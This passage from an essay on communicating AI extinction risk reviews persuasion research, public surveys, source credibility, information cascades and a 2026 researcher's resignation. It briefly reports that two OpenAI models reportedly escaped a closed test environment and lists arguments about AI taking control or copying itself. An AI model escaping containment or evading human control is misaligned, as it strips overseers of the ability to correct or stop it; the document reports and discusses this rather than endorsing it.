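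The effect may also depend on what listeners already think. In 1945, Carl Hovland and his colleagues gave American soldiers either a one-sided or a two-sided argument that the war against Japan would be long. The two-sided version worked better on men who had initially disagreed, and the one-sided version worked better on men who had agreed.

### Answering objections in advance

Inoculation means warning people of a weak objection and answering it in advance, so that they resist it when they meet it later. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* describes two parts: people realize that someone may challenge their view, and they get arguments against the challenge.

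In pooled experiments, people who received an inoculation message resisted later attacks on their views about 0.43 standard deviations better than people who received no message. The protection weakened after about two weeks. It worked about as well against objections the message hadn't mentioned as against those it had, which suggests that an advocate doesn't need to answer every possible objection.

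Much of the recent work on inoculation is about misinformation, and little of it tests whether the effect lasts. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies with 42,530 people, and 35 of the studies took their measurements immediately. Inoculation may also make people suspicious of true statements. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* cites studies that found this and reports its own test for it. Its inoculation about accuracy made people slightly better at recognizing false arguments for delaying climate action (0.11 standard deviations), but no better at judging the other kinds of statement.

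Inoculation protects a view that someone already holds. A person who has never thought AI dangerous has no view to protect, so for them, answering an objection is part of making the case for AI risk. The theory also presupposes that the original view is accurate. That is fair for the view that approved vaccines are safe, but experts disagree about AI, and the same technique could help a complacent person resist a good argument.

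### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group known for surveying AI researchers about the future of their field, came across the effect of counterarguments by accident. In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young had written up ten arguments that AI threatens humanity and wanted to know which ones the public would find convincing. The group's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the four polls that followed, which Grace calls "small and scrappy." AI Impacts recruited about 570 Americans through the online service Positly, 500 of them for the main poll.

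Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempowered. They then read one argument, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate. For comparison, some participants read a control text. It was presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

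In the first poll, each argument had counterarguments listed beneath it. For example, one argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so AI with abilities superior to ours will dominate us. A counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't clearly dominated them. None of the counterarguments comes with a reply, so each entry is a nonrefutational two-sided message.

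When the poll included counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. If those who changed their estimates had been equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. In the main poll, which left out the counterarguments, 20% of people (roughly 100) raised their estimates, 15% (roughly 75) lowered them and 65% didn't change them. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size about 7% of the time. The evidence for the fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the rise, even though it comes from only 40 people. But AI Impacts compared separate polls instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not, so another difference between the polls could have contributed.

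The average estimate in the main poll rose very slightly, by "about 1.3%", among people who read a real argument. AI Impacts does not specify whether this means percentage points, which is the more natural reading, or a relative increase. An average of 24% would rise to about 25.3% in the first case and about 24.3% in the second.

### Text boxes, sliders and buttons

Participants gave their estimates by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range such as 5–25%. The format made a big difference.

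People who used a slider changed their answers more often, in both directions. Grace thinks this is because it's hard to hit the same number twice if you don't remember it. If so, many of the changes were accidents. People who used buttons changed about as often as people who typed. This surprised Grace, since someone has to change their mind by a fair amount to land in a different range.

People who used buttons also gave substantially lower estimates before they read anything. Young suspects that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Converting the ranges into numbers may also have lowered the estimates. AI Impacts counted each range as something like its geometric mean, which for 5–25% is about 11%, so a person who would have typed 20% could be recorded as 11%.

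The mean is also a poor guide to the typical answer. The survey's mean was 24% but its median was 11%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Anyone comparing estimates of extinction risk from two surveys should check that both used the same answer format and reported the same kind of average. The survey at Soares's Harvard talk, for example, offered only one range below 5%.

### Which arguments did best

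AI Impacts ranked the arguments by how much they raised people's estimates:

| Result | Argument | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Human non-alignment | AI could give some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic |
| | Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the development of dangerous technologies and give more people access to them |
| | Loss of control via speed | Events may move too fast for people to steer them |
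| Middle | Second species | AI will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals |
| | Competent non-aligned agents | Highly capable AI systems will pursue goals that are bad for people |
| | Loss of control via inferiority | People will leave most decisions to more competent AI systems and lose control of the future |
| Poor | Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand how their systems work, which makes bad surprises more likely |
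| | Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that harms everyone involved |
| | Large impacts | AI will change the world a great deal, and big changes tend to bring big risks |
| Worst | Expert opinion | Experts think there is a substantial chance of catastrophe |

Grace notices that the three best arguments describe familiar human processes getting out of control, while the next three describe dangerous new agents. This could help an advocate choose what to emphasize, but the evidence for the ranking is weak. Only about 45 people saw each argument in the main poll, and about 16 of them changed their answer, if the share was similar across arguments. AI Impacts also tested only one wording of each argument.

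The music text was among the worst at raising estimates but ranked third for how compelling participants found it. Grace takes this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise. A more charitable interpretation is that participants may have rated it as an argument that AI will contribute to music, and it is a good one. In that case, asking people how compelling they find a message reveals little about whether it makes them think AI is dangerous.

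Grace was surprised that the argument from expert opinion failed, because advocates use it so often. Its wording may explain why. It cites a range of 0.4% to 5% as an example of the "substantial credence" that experts give to catastrophe. Most participants had probably started above 5%, since the median was 11%, so they learned from the argument that experts were less worried than they were. Lowering their estimates was a sensible response and doesn't show that they distrust experts. Even the 16.2% average among the AI researchers whom Kestin and Soares use for comparison is lower than the public's 24%. Advocates should therefore find out what their audience believes before citing an expert survey.

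### Why counterarguments might lower estimates

The reversal in the AI Impacts survey has at least four possible explanations, and more than one could be true. One commenter on the post suggested following each counterargument with a response, which would help to tell them apart because they predict different results:

| Explanation | What should happen if a reply follows every counterargument |
|---|---|
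| The arguments for AI risk are weak | Estimates return roughly to where they started and go no higher |
| The counterarguments are strong | Estimates recover only as far as the replies deserve, so good replies work much better than empty ones |
| The mere presence of an objection signals doubt | Quality hardly matters: a feeble objection does as much damage as a good one, and almost any reply repairs it |
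| The survey is too noisy | No stable pattern appears, and a larger study may not find the original fall either |

Weak arguments for AI risk would explain why estimates barely rose in the main poll. They can't by themselves explain why estimates fell when people also saw counterarguments, because the same arguments caused no fall when they appeared alone. If the counterarguments are strong, the people who lowered their estimates were reasoning well, and there is no bias to correct. Some of the counterarguments deserve a serious answer, such as the observation that powerful countries dominate weaker ones without wiping them out.

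Many people lowered their estimates while calling the argument fairly compelling, which fits the idea that any objection signals doubt. But a 2024 poll on SB 1047, the California AI safety bill, suggests that people can hear objections without changing their position. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports on a survey of 1,018 likely voters, with questions written jointly by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favors regulation, and Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. After reading both sides' arguments, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support in AIPI's three earlier polls that summer had ranged from 59% to 70%, according to The American Prospect, which also describes a Chamber of Commerce poll with a hostile question that found 46% opposed. Compared with AIPI's earlier polls, including the other side's case did not noticeably reduce support.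 However, the poll measured support for a policy, not belief in the risk.

Noise certainly accounts for some of the results. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

### When somebody answers the objections

Live events come closer to pairing objections with replies, but their results conflict. At the Harvard book talk, where Soares could answer the counterarguments, the average estimate rose. Kestin and Soares write that Kestin had gathered objections from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models might be better able to understand human goals than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The researchers suggest this point may help explain why two self-described experts lowered their estimates.

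At a public Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against the claim that AI poses an existential threat, and Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark defended it. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with the claim beforehand, but LeCun and Mitchell won by gaining 4% of the vote, according to the technology blog Global Nerdy. This is weak evidence because the shift was small and came from one audience. Still, arguments face a harder test from critics who can respond to each reply than from a moderator who raises objections and moves on.

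A conversation lets an advocate respond to a listener's specific doubts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that British adults who discussed a political issue with an AI model changed their views 41% to 52% more than those who read a static message written by AI. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. Conversations also supply more information and hold people's attention longer, so we can't tell from this comparison alone how much responding to doubts mattered.

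A better experiment would randomly assign people to one of five texts:

1. something unrelated to AI;
2. an argument for AI risk;
3. the argument followed by counterarguments;
4. the argument, the counterarguments and a reply to each;
5. all of that, followed by the critics' response to the replies.

The final version would show whether people simply side with whoever speaks last. Critics of AI risk arguments should write the counterarguments, so that nobody can accuse the researchers of choosing easy ones. Some participants should see deliberately weak objections or empty replies, because the explanations differ most on whether argument quality matters. Everyone should type their estimates and see their first answer when giving the second, so that a forgotten answer isn't mistaken for a change of mind.

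In the pooled research, answering objections rather than only mentioning them makes a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations. Researchers would need roughly 230 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, and many more to detect differences between good and poor replies.

The design could also use video. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* reports experiments in which participants watched mock television discussions between vaccination opponents and advocates for science. The researchers varied features of the discussion, such as whether the opponents were outnumbered. A version about AI risk could keep the critic's words the same and change only the advocate's answers.

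### When to raise an objection unprompted

In the AI Impacts survey, people gave their second estimate moments after reading the argument. The public has weeks to hear counterarguments, so a quick survey may overstate the lasting effect of a one-sided message. Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis showed this in 1953 with recordings arguing that the Soviet Union would need at least five years to produce atomic bombs in large numbers. One-sided and two-sided recordings worked about equally well at first. After listeners heard the opposing case, the one-sided recording lost nearly all its effect, while the two-sided one kept most of it.

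Objections can also be hard to dislodge once people accept them. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 samples with 6,878 people, found that correcting false claims had large effects (1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations), but the claims still influenced people afterward (0.75 to 1.06). This influence was stronger when people had thought of their own reasons to believe the claims. The research covers only misinformation, and a good objection to an AI risk argument may be true. Even so, an advocate with a sound answer to an objection has reason to give it early.

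An advocate should therefore raise an objection when listeners probably have it in mind already or will soon hear it, and when there is room to answer it. "Why couldn't we just switch it off?" is worth raising with almost any audience. Supporters who are about to talk to their neighbors or legislators also need to hear the objections, even though they already agree, because other people will raise them. It is usually better to leave an objection out of a poster or 15-second advertisement that has no space to answer it. Advocates also gain little by introducing the public to obscure technical disputes that people are unlikely to encounter otherwise.

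The advocate should answer the version of an objection that its best defenders would give. Inoculation traditionally uses weakened objections, but someone who has heard only a weak version may feel misled when they hear the real one. If the advocate has only a partial answer, they can say so and explain how much the objection lowers their estimate of the risk. The pooled studies suggest this may make the message slightly less persuasive. On topics other than advertising, though, leaving objections unanswered did not significantly reduce the speaker's credibility.

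*A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* describes guidance from the World Health Organization's European office for people who face vocal opponents of vaccines in public. They can respond with facts, or point out a flaw in the opponent's reasoning, such as demanding that a vaccine be 100% safe when no medical product is. Someone warning about AI risk could similarly reply to "Nobody can say exactly how AI would kill us" that a novice can't say exactly how a chess champion will win either. But that reply addresses only the demand for an exact prediction. Critics who doubt that AI will ever outmatch humans to that degree, or that it will try to defeat them, need an answer about AI itself.

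## Who is speaking: trust, motive and the example of others

Few people can judge for themselves whether a capable AI could copy itself to other computers, or whether a critic's rebuttal is sound. They find it easier to judge the speaker. Psychologists use the term source credibility for how believable a speaker seems because of who they are. Relying on it is often sensible, since a structural engineer's opinion of a cracked bridge is better evidence than a passerby's. It becomes a bias when belief depends on something unrelated to whether the speaker is right, such as fame.

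### Expertise and motive

In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on questions such as whether atomic submarines were feasible. Some students thought the article came from a trusted source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others thought the same text came from a distrusted one, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Right after reading, a net 23% of opinions moved toward the article's conclusion when the source was trusted, compared with 7% when it wasn't. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with their sources.

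In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two reasons to doubt a speaker: knowledge bias, where the speaker's background has given them a skewed picture, and reporting bias, where the speaker won't say what they really think. A chief executive may show reporting bias by saying whatever suits investors. A safety researcher may be frank but still have a knowledge bias, since they may have entered the field because they were already worried and may spend every day with equally worried colleagues.

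People suspect a speaker of reporting bias much less when the speaker argues against their own interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and her colleagues, a convicted criminal persuaded people when he argued that prosecutors should have more power, but not when he argued that they should have less. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018) found something similar when they showed Americans corrections of false claims about climate change and varied the speaker. Corrections from Republicans, whom people don't expect to defend climate science, worked best.

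Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes only the speaker of an extinction warning about AI. Engagious came closest when it dropped the AI executives from its script, but it also made other changes. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites an argument by Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman that experts strongly influence how the public sees AI risk, but this leaves open which experts have that influence and how strong it is.

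Most Americans have little trust in company leaders. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 74% had not much trust in them or none at all, and only 3% had a lot. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked survey respondents who should decide whether to develop such systems. Respondents put international scientific organizations, government regulators and independent scientific organizations ahead of the companies building them.

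### Copying other people

Listeners also look at how others react, which the psychologist Robert Cialdini calls social proof. In 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. 75% of the students who were alone reported it, but only 10% did when two other people in the room, secretly working for the researchers, ignored the smoke. Someone who hears that AI could end humanity and then sees coworkers carrying on as normal is in a similar position. The coworkers may be just as uneasy and may also be watching how others react.

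Social proof can also make popularity depend heavily on chance. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some people saw no download counts. The rest were divided among eight groups and saw only their own group's counts. One song finished first in one group and 40th in another. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but small early differences in downloads decided much of how the other songs ranked.

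Economists model this as an information cascade. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be true or false, and each person has a private clue that points the right way 70% of the time. People decide one after another, and each can see the earlier decisions. Anna's clue suggests that the warning is true, so she believes it. Ben's clue agrees, so he believes it too. Carla's clue suggests that it is false, but Anna's and Ben's decisions reveal two clues against her one, so she sensibly sides with them. Everyone after Carla is in the same position and ignores their own clue.

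Anna and Ben are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 0.09 ÷ 0.58, or about 16%. It is still 16% after a million people have joined them, because none of those people added a clue.

A related process is the availability cascade, in which talk about a risk makes it seem more plausible and so prompts more talk. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, who described it in 1999, argued that some people join in because they learn from others, and some to avoid looking callous or ignorant.

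### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on the social network X that he was leaving the AI company Anthropic. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research there and at its rival OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

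Other researchers had quit with public warnings before, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out. Far fewer people saw them:

| Who resigned | When | What they warned of | Views on X | Opinion on data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million | Opposition barely tracked |
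| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours | Turning toward majority opposition |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade | Over 100 million within days | At least 71% against a local one |

One explanation is that colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon, and they are harder to dismiss as disgruntled than someone who quit. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive."

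But endorsement by current staff can't be enough on its own. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic cofounders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. According to Lichtenberg, the letter did not bring the same political response. Perhaps people are less likely to pass on a careful request for policy tools than one man's statement that he fears death.

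Lichtenberg also stresses anger over data centers, the buildings that house AI's computers. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents didn't think building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. The anger had been growing for months. In a February poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI and 21% named job losses. People who already resented the industry may have been readier to pass on an accusation from inside it, but the July letter reached much the same public.

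A cascade could explain why Coxon's post spread when similar ones did not. If early sharing depends partly on luck, as it did with the songs, one warning can spread a hundred times as far as another without being a hundred times better. This fits with the other explanations, since public anger and a senior colleague's support would both make a cascade easier to start.

One case can't show how much each of these factors mattered, because they all occurred together. The posts also differed in content, although Lichtenberg calls Leike's "nearly identical." A complaint about a company's priorities is much less alarming than a prediction that everyone could die within a few years. AI had also changed. In July, two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a closed test environment, so readers in September had more reason to take such a warning seriously than readers in 2024.

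Better data could narrow the possible explanations. If hourly view counts showed that the post was already spreading at full speed before Hubinger wrote anything, his endorsement could not have started the spread. If people near disputed data centers shared the post no more than others did, anger about those buildings would look less important. To measure the role of luck, researchers would need to release the same warning into several separate groups, as Salganik and his colleagues did with songs.

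### What 100 million views can show

Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's reach doesn't make his claim more credible than Sharma's or Hinton's. In the model with Anna and Ben, cascades are right more often than wrong, but a cascade's size adds no evidence that it is right. Viewing a post also doesn't mean agreeing with it, and some people saw Coxon's post because a friend was mocking it. X can count the same person more than once, so Lichtenberg is wrong to treat 100 million views as 100 million accounts.

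The post also spread without offering people anything to do. It had over 150 million views by the time Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* that Coxon had failed to answer "the most essential question," which was how people should respond. Its spread fits Vlasceanu's finding that gloomy messages can increase sharing without increasing effort.

Few polls asked the same question before and after the post, so they are limited evidence of whether it changed opinion. The share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast shows no sign of a jump. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63% in February. YouGov found 71% in May (YouGov, 2026) and 63% in a summer poll. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC figure of 64% in late September. These polls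 offered different answer options, which could hide a small change.

Quinnipiac University repeated one of its own questions after the resignation and found that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. But someone could become much more worried about extinction without changing their answer to a question about daily life.

YouGov's reports suggest the opposite. YouGov described American concerns about AI as "rising quickly" after a poll on September 18–21, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings. But the post may not have caused the rise. YouGov found that concern about AI ending the human race had also risen between March 2025 and the middle of that year, without any comparable event. Gallup (2026) reported that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about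 AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes.

### The sales-pitch argument

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt." Many people suspected one anyway, because Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion.

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), the communication scholar Michael Serazio argues that warnings of catastrophe can help AI companies sell their technology. The companies need investors to believe that they are building the most powerful technology in history, and hardly anything sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilization. Such a machine would also seem able to handle everyday tasks like answering emails. Serazio thinks a sincere warning can still serve as advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it to, and he doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

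Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that while cigarette companies answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, AI companies talk about future catastrophes. He says this makes present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can manage what they have built. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated an industry-backed warning about extinction and moments later praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

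In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball objects to this deference. He finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation caused such a panic, and thinks journalists assumed that the people who make AI must know best. Building a system and predicting its effect on civilization are indeed different skills, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

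Serazio gives a good reason to think the warnings can benefit AI companies. That doesn't show that the speakers are insincere, and even if they were, the danger could still be real. But it is a reason to get information about the danger from people who don't profit from the warnings.

Listeners can do that with AI. The industry may have amplified the idea of AI extinction, but it did not invent it. Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings, which came before today's AI companies were worth anything like what they are now. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely.

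Warning of extinction would also be an odd way to market AI. Kayser-Bril observes that the nuclear industry always played down catastrophes, presumably because fear is bad for business. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes like efficiency and empowerment, so companies evidently don't think talk of extinction attracts ordinary customers. It could still appeal to investors. But Coxon's warning also led politicians to call for a treaty on superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban it. A ban would be very costly for a company that hopes to build superintelligence.

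This makes it hard to say what counts as a statement against interest. Someone who thinks fear drives investors away will see Hubinger's statement as brave. Someone who thinks fear attracts them will see the same statement as a pitch. Listeners therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on guessing how investors will react:

| What to check | More likely if the aim is to sell | More likely if the speaker is worried |
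|---|---|---|
| Policy | Backs voluntary rules, or rules that mainly burden rivals | Backs binding limits that would delay their own products |
| Money | Keeps everything they stand to gain | Gives some of it up |
| Consistency | Warns mostly when raising money | Said the same before having a stake, or in private |
| Detail | Stresses how powerful the product is | Admits specific failures and missing safeguards |

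Giving up money is a costly signal, an action that an insincere person would find too expensive to fake. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares in the company. He therefore had nothing to gain from raising its value. But he still owns shares in OpenAI, so the signal is weaker than it would be if he had no stake in the industry, and resigning publicly can also bring a person attention or a new career.

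Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of employees who seriously feared extinction would quit this way, and 0.1% of those who didn't. Coxon's resignation would then multiply the odds that his fear is genuine by 20. It would raise the odds that he is right by much less, because thousands of people work at AI companies and a few would probably quit in alarm even if the danger were small.

The share sale offers another check. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had to describe the risk in its prospectus, the document that tells investors what they are buying. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, but lawyers encourage companies to list every conceivable danger for that reason, so mentioning extinction would prove little. A marked difference between what a company tells investors and what it tells reporters would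 reveal more.

### "If they believed it, they would stop"

Listeners also judge speakers by what they do. Kayser-Bril notes that in March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but all kept building them. He suspects the moratorium's real purpose was something else.

Climate communicators face the same suspicion. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber (2016) found that when people were told a climate researcher had a large carbon footprint, they considered the researcher less credible and were less inclined to follow the researcher's advice on saving energy. In a 2019 follow-up, researchers who had since cut their footprint recovered much of their credibility. In a Connecticut field study, Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018) found that volunteers who had installed solar panels through a local program recruited 63% more neighbors than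 volunteers who hadn't. Volunteers weren't randomly assigned to install panels, but follow-up experiments suggested that people took installation as a sign that the volunteer believed in solar panels.

The inference is reasonable, but weaker for AI than for solar panels. Anyone can install a panel, whereas one company that stops building AI may only let its competitors take the lead. An executive could think the chance of catastrophe is 20% if their company quits and 18% if it stays, because it is more careful than its competitors. That executive could call for everyone to stop, yet refuse to stop first, without contradicting themselves.

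It is also a very convenient belief for an executive, so listeners are right to want more than the executive's word for it. They could ask what the company would do if its rivals agreed to stop, and whether it has lobbied for an agreement that would bind it. Employees who stay can answer a similar question by explaining what they accomplish there and what would make them leave. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he also said that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners, and that "excessive paranoia" about rivals sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead.

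### When a risk becomes a party matter

People may also reject a warning because accepting it would put them at odds with their own group. The legal scholar Dan Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition. One person's opinion about a national danger hardly affects the danger, but that person can lose friends over it. People may therefore have a strong personal reason, perhaps one they don't notice, to believe what their group believes.

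Kahan and his colleagues tested this on 1,111 Americans with a table of invented results. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream looks effective because 223 is the largest number. Other participants were given the same numbers as data on whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. They were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among those with weak math skills and 45 among those with strong ones. The researchers concluded that skilled people use their skill selectively.

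That last conclusion is disputed. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman failed to reproduce it in 2017, and Kahan and Ellen Peters replied that reports of its failure were exaggerated. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. The basic pattern also has a more innocent explanation. People who have good reason to think a policy works should look harder at a table that seems to show otherwise. Their scrutiny is biased only if it depends on what their group believes rather than on evidence they already have.

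AI risk has become more partisan, but the size of the gap depends on the question, as these results from YouGov show:

| What people said | When | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | Summer 2026 | 68% | 56% |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | Early 2026 | 46% | 37% |
| AI's risks are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% |

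The gap on pace appears to have grown from 5 points to 12 over the summer, but with only a few hundred people sampled per party, much of that increase could be due to chance. An earlier study by Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. Most of the evidence for a divide is therefore recent, and some of it predates Coxon's post.

The parties differ more on what to give up for safety. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's September poll as finding that many Americans, particularly Trump voters, also want to stay ahead of China. Respondents were split on whether slowing down was worth the risk of falling behind. A Republican who accepts that AI is dangerous but fears a Chinese lead more is weighing two risks, and calling that identity protection would need separate evidence.

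Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party has an advantage on AI, although 67% disapprove of how President Trump has handled it. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more on the issue. After Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" while Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. If politicians from both parties keep expressing similar concern, voters will have less reason to treat the danger as a test of party loyalty.

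### Choosing and introducing a speaker

Advocates can choose who speaks and what the audience learns about the speaker. The climate research gives some reason to look for speakers the audience wouldn't expect, such as a conservative who supports business and still wants limits on superintelligence. The speaker has to hold that view already. A warning from an engineer who builds AI products may also be more informative than one from a safety researcher, because fewer people become product engineers out of fear of AI.

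Speakers should disclose their stake before a critic does. A speaker could write, "I worked at an AI company and still own shares in it. I support a licensing law that would probably make them worth less." Listeners can then decide how much to discount the rest of the argument, and the speaker's support for a law that would probably lose them money is better evidence of sincerity than a promise to be honest.

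Advocates should also be exact about what supporters have endorsed. In 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Morris (2026) points out in *VET* that some may have meant only that the risk wasn't zero, possibly over a very long period, but headlines implied that experts thought extinction might be near. Advocates who cite the signatures can quote the statement and separately give named individuals' estimates of the risk. They can leave out the number of people who viewed a warning.

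## When rejection is disagreement, and what honest framing allows

Some people who reject warnings about AI have understood the argument and found it weak, or accept part of it but think something else matters more. Others might worry more if they thought more clearly, and advice on warning people often assumes this is true of people in general. An advocate who takes them all to be biased will answer the wrong objection, and may feel entitled to use methods that are hard to justify using on someone who simply disagrees.

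### Why 342 Americans disagreed

The extinction statement that hundreds of scientists and executives signed in 2023 came from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It called for making the risk a global priority, and named pandemics and nuclear war as dangers on a similar scale. The research group Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample of 1,101 people to explain their answers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* covers the comments of the 342 who disagreed:

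| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | A typical comment, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Climate change will get us long before AI does |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Governments using AI against their own people are a greater danger |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take dictation reliably |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | AI only does what people program it to do |
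| AI has benefits | 8.8% | We should embrace it |
| AI isn't capable of harm | 5.0% | It has no consciousness |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% | People watch too many films |

A comment could count under several headings, and the sample came from an online panel without weighting, so the shares are rough.

The most common reason for rejecting the statement was about priorities, which the wording encouraged by putting AI on a level with nuclear war. Many people objected to that comparison, but they could still want governments to reduce the danger from AI. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43.3% compared with 27.8%), perhaps because more of them had climate change in mind.

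Some of the other reasons rest on factual mistakes. For example, "it only does what people program it to do" is wrong because developers don't program modern AI rule by rule. An advocate can correct that with ordinary argument, without a theory of bias. "Not yet" is harder to assess because it supports doing nothing now only if there will be time to act later, and few people said whether they believed that. The comments date from 2023, and a person who judged AI by Siri then might give a different answer today.

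Rethink Priorities warns that the reasons people gave may be rationalizations, thought up afterward to justify a view they hold for other reasons. An interviewer could look for this by answering an objection and seeing whether the person's view changes. Suppose someone says that AI can't hurt anyone without a body, then learns that a program could pay people online to do physical work. If they accept this but still disagree, the lack of a body may never have been their real reason. Or they may have had other good reasons all along, in which case they can sensibly keep their view. Asking for every reason at the start would help tell these cases apart, because someone who is rationalizing is more likely to produce new reasons as the old ones fail.

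The same suspicion applies to people who agreed with the statement. Many of them just repeated that AI was risky, and Rethink Priorities didn't formally analyze their comments.

### What naming a bias leaves open

In his chapter on biases and global risks, Yudkowsky (2008) warns that any true idea a person dislikes will seem to fit at least one psychological error. Researchers have identified more than 200 cognitive biases, many of them overlapping, according to Davies and Roy-Stang's (2025) review of those that could affect judgments of AI.

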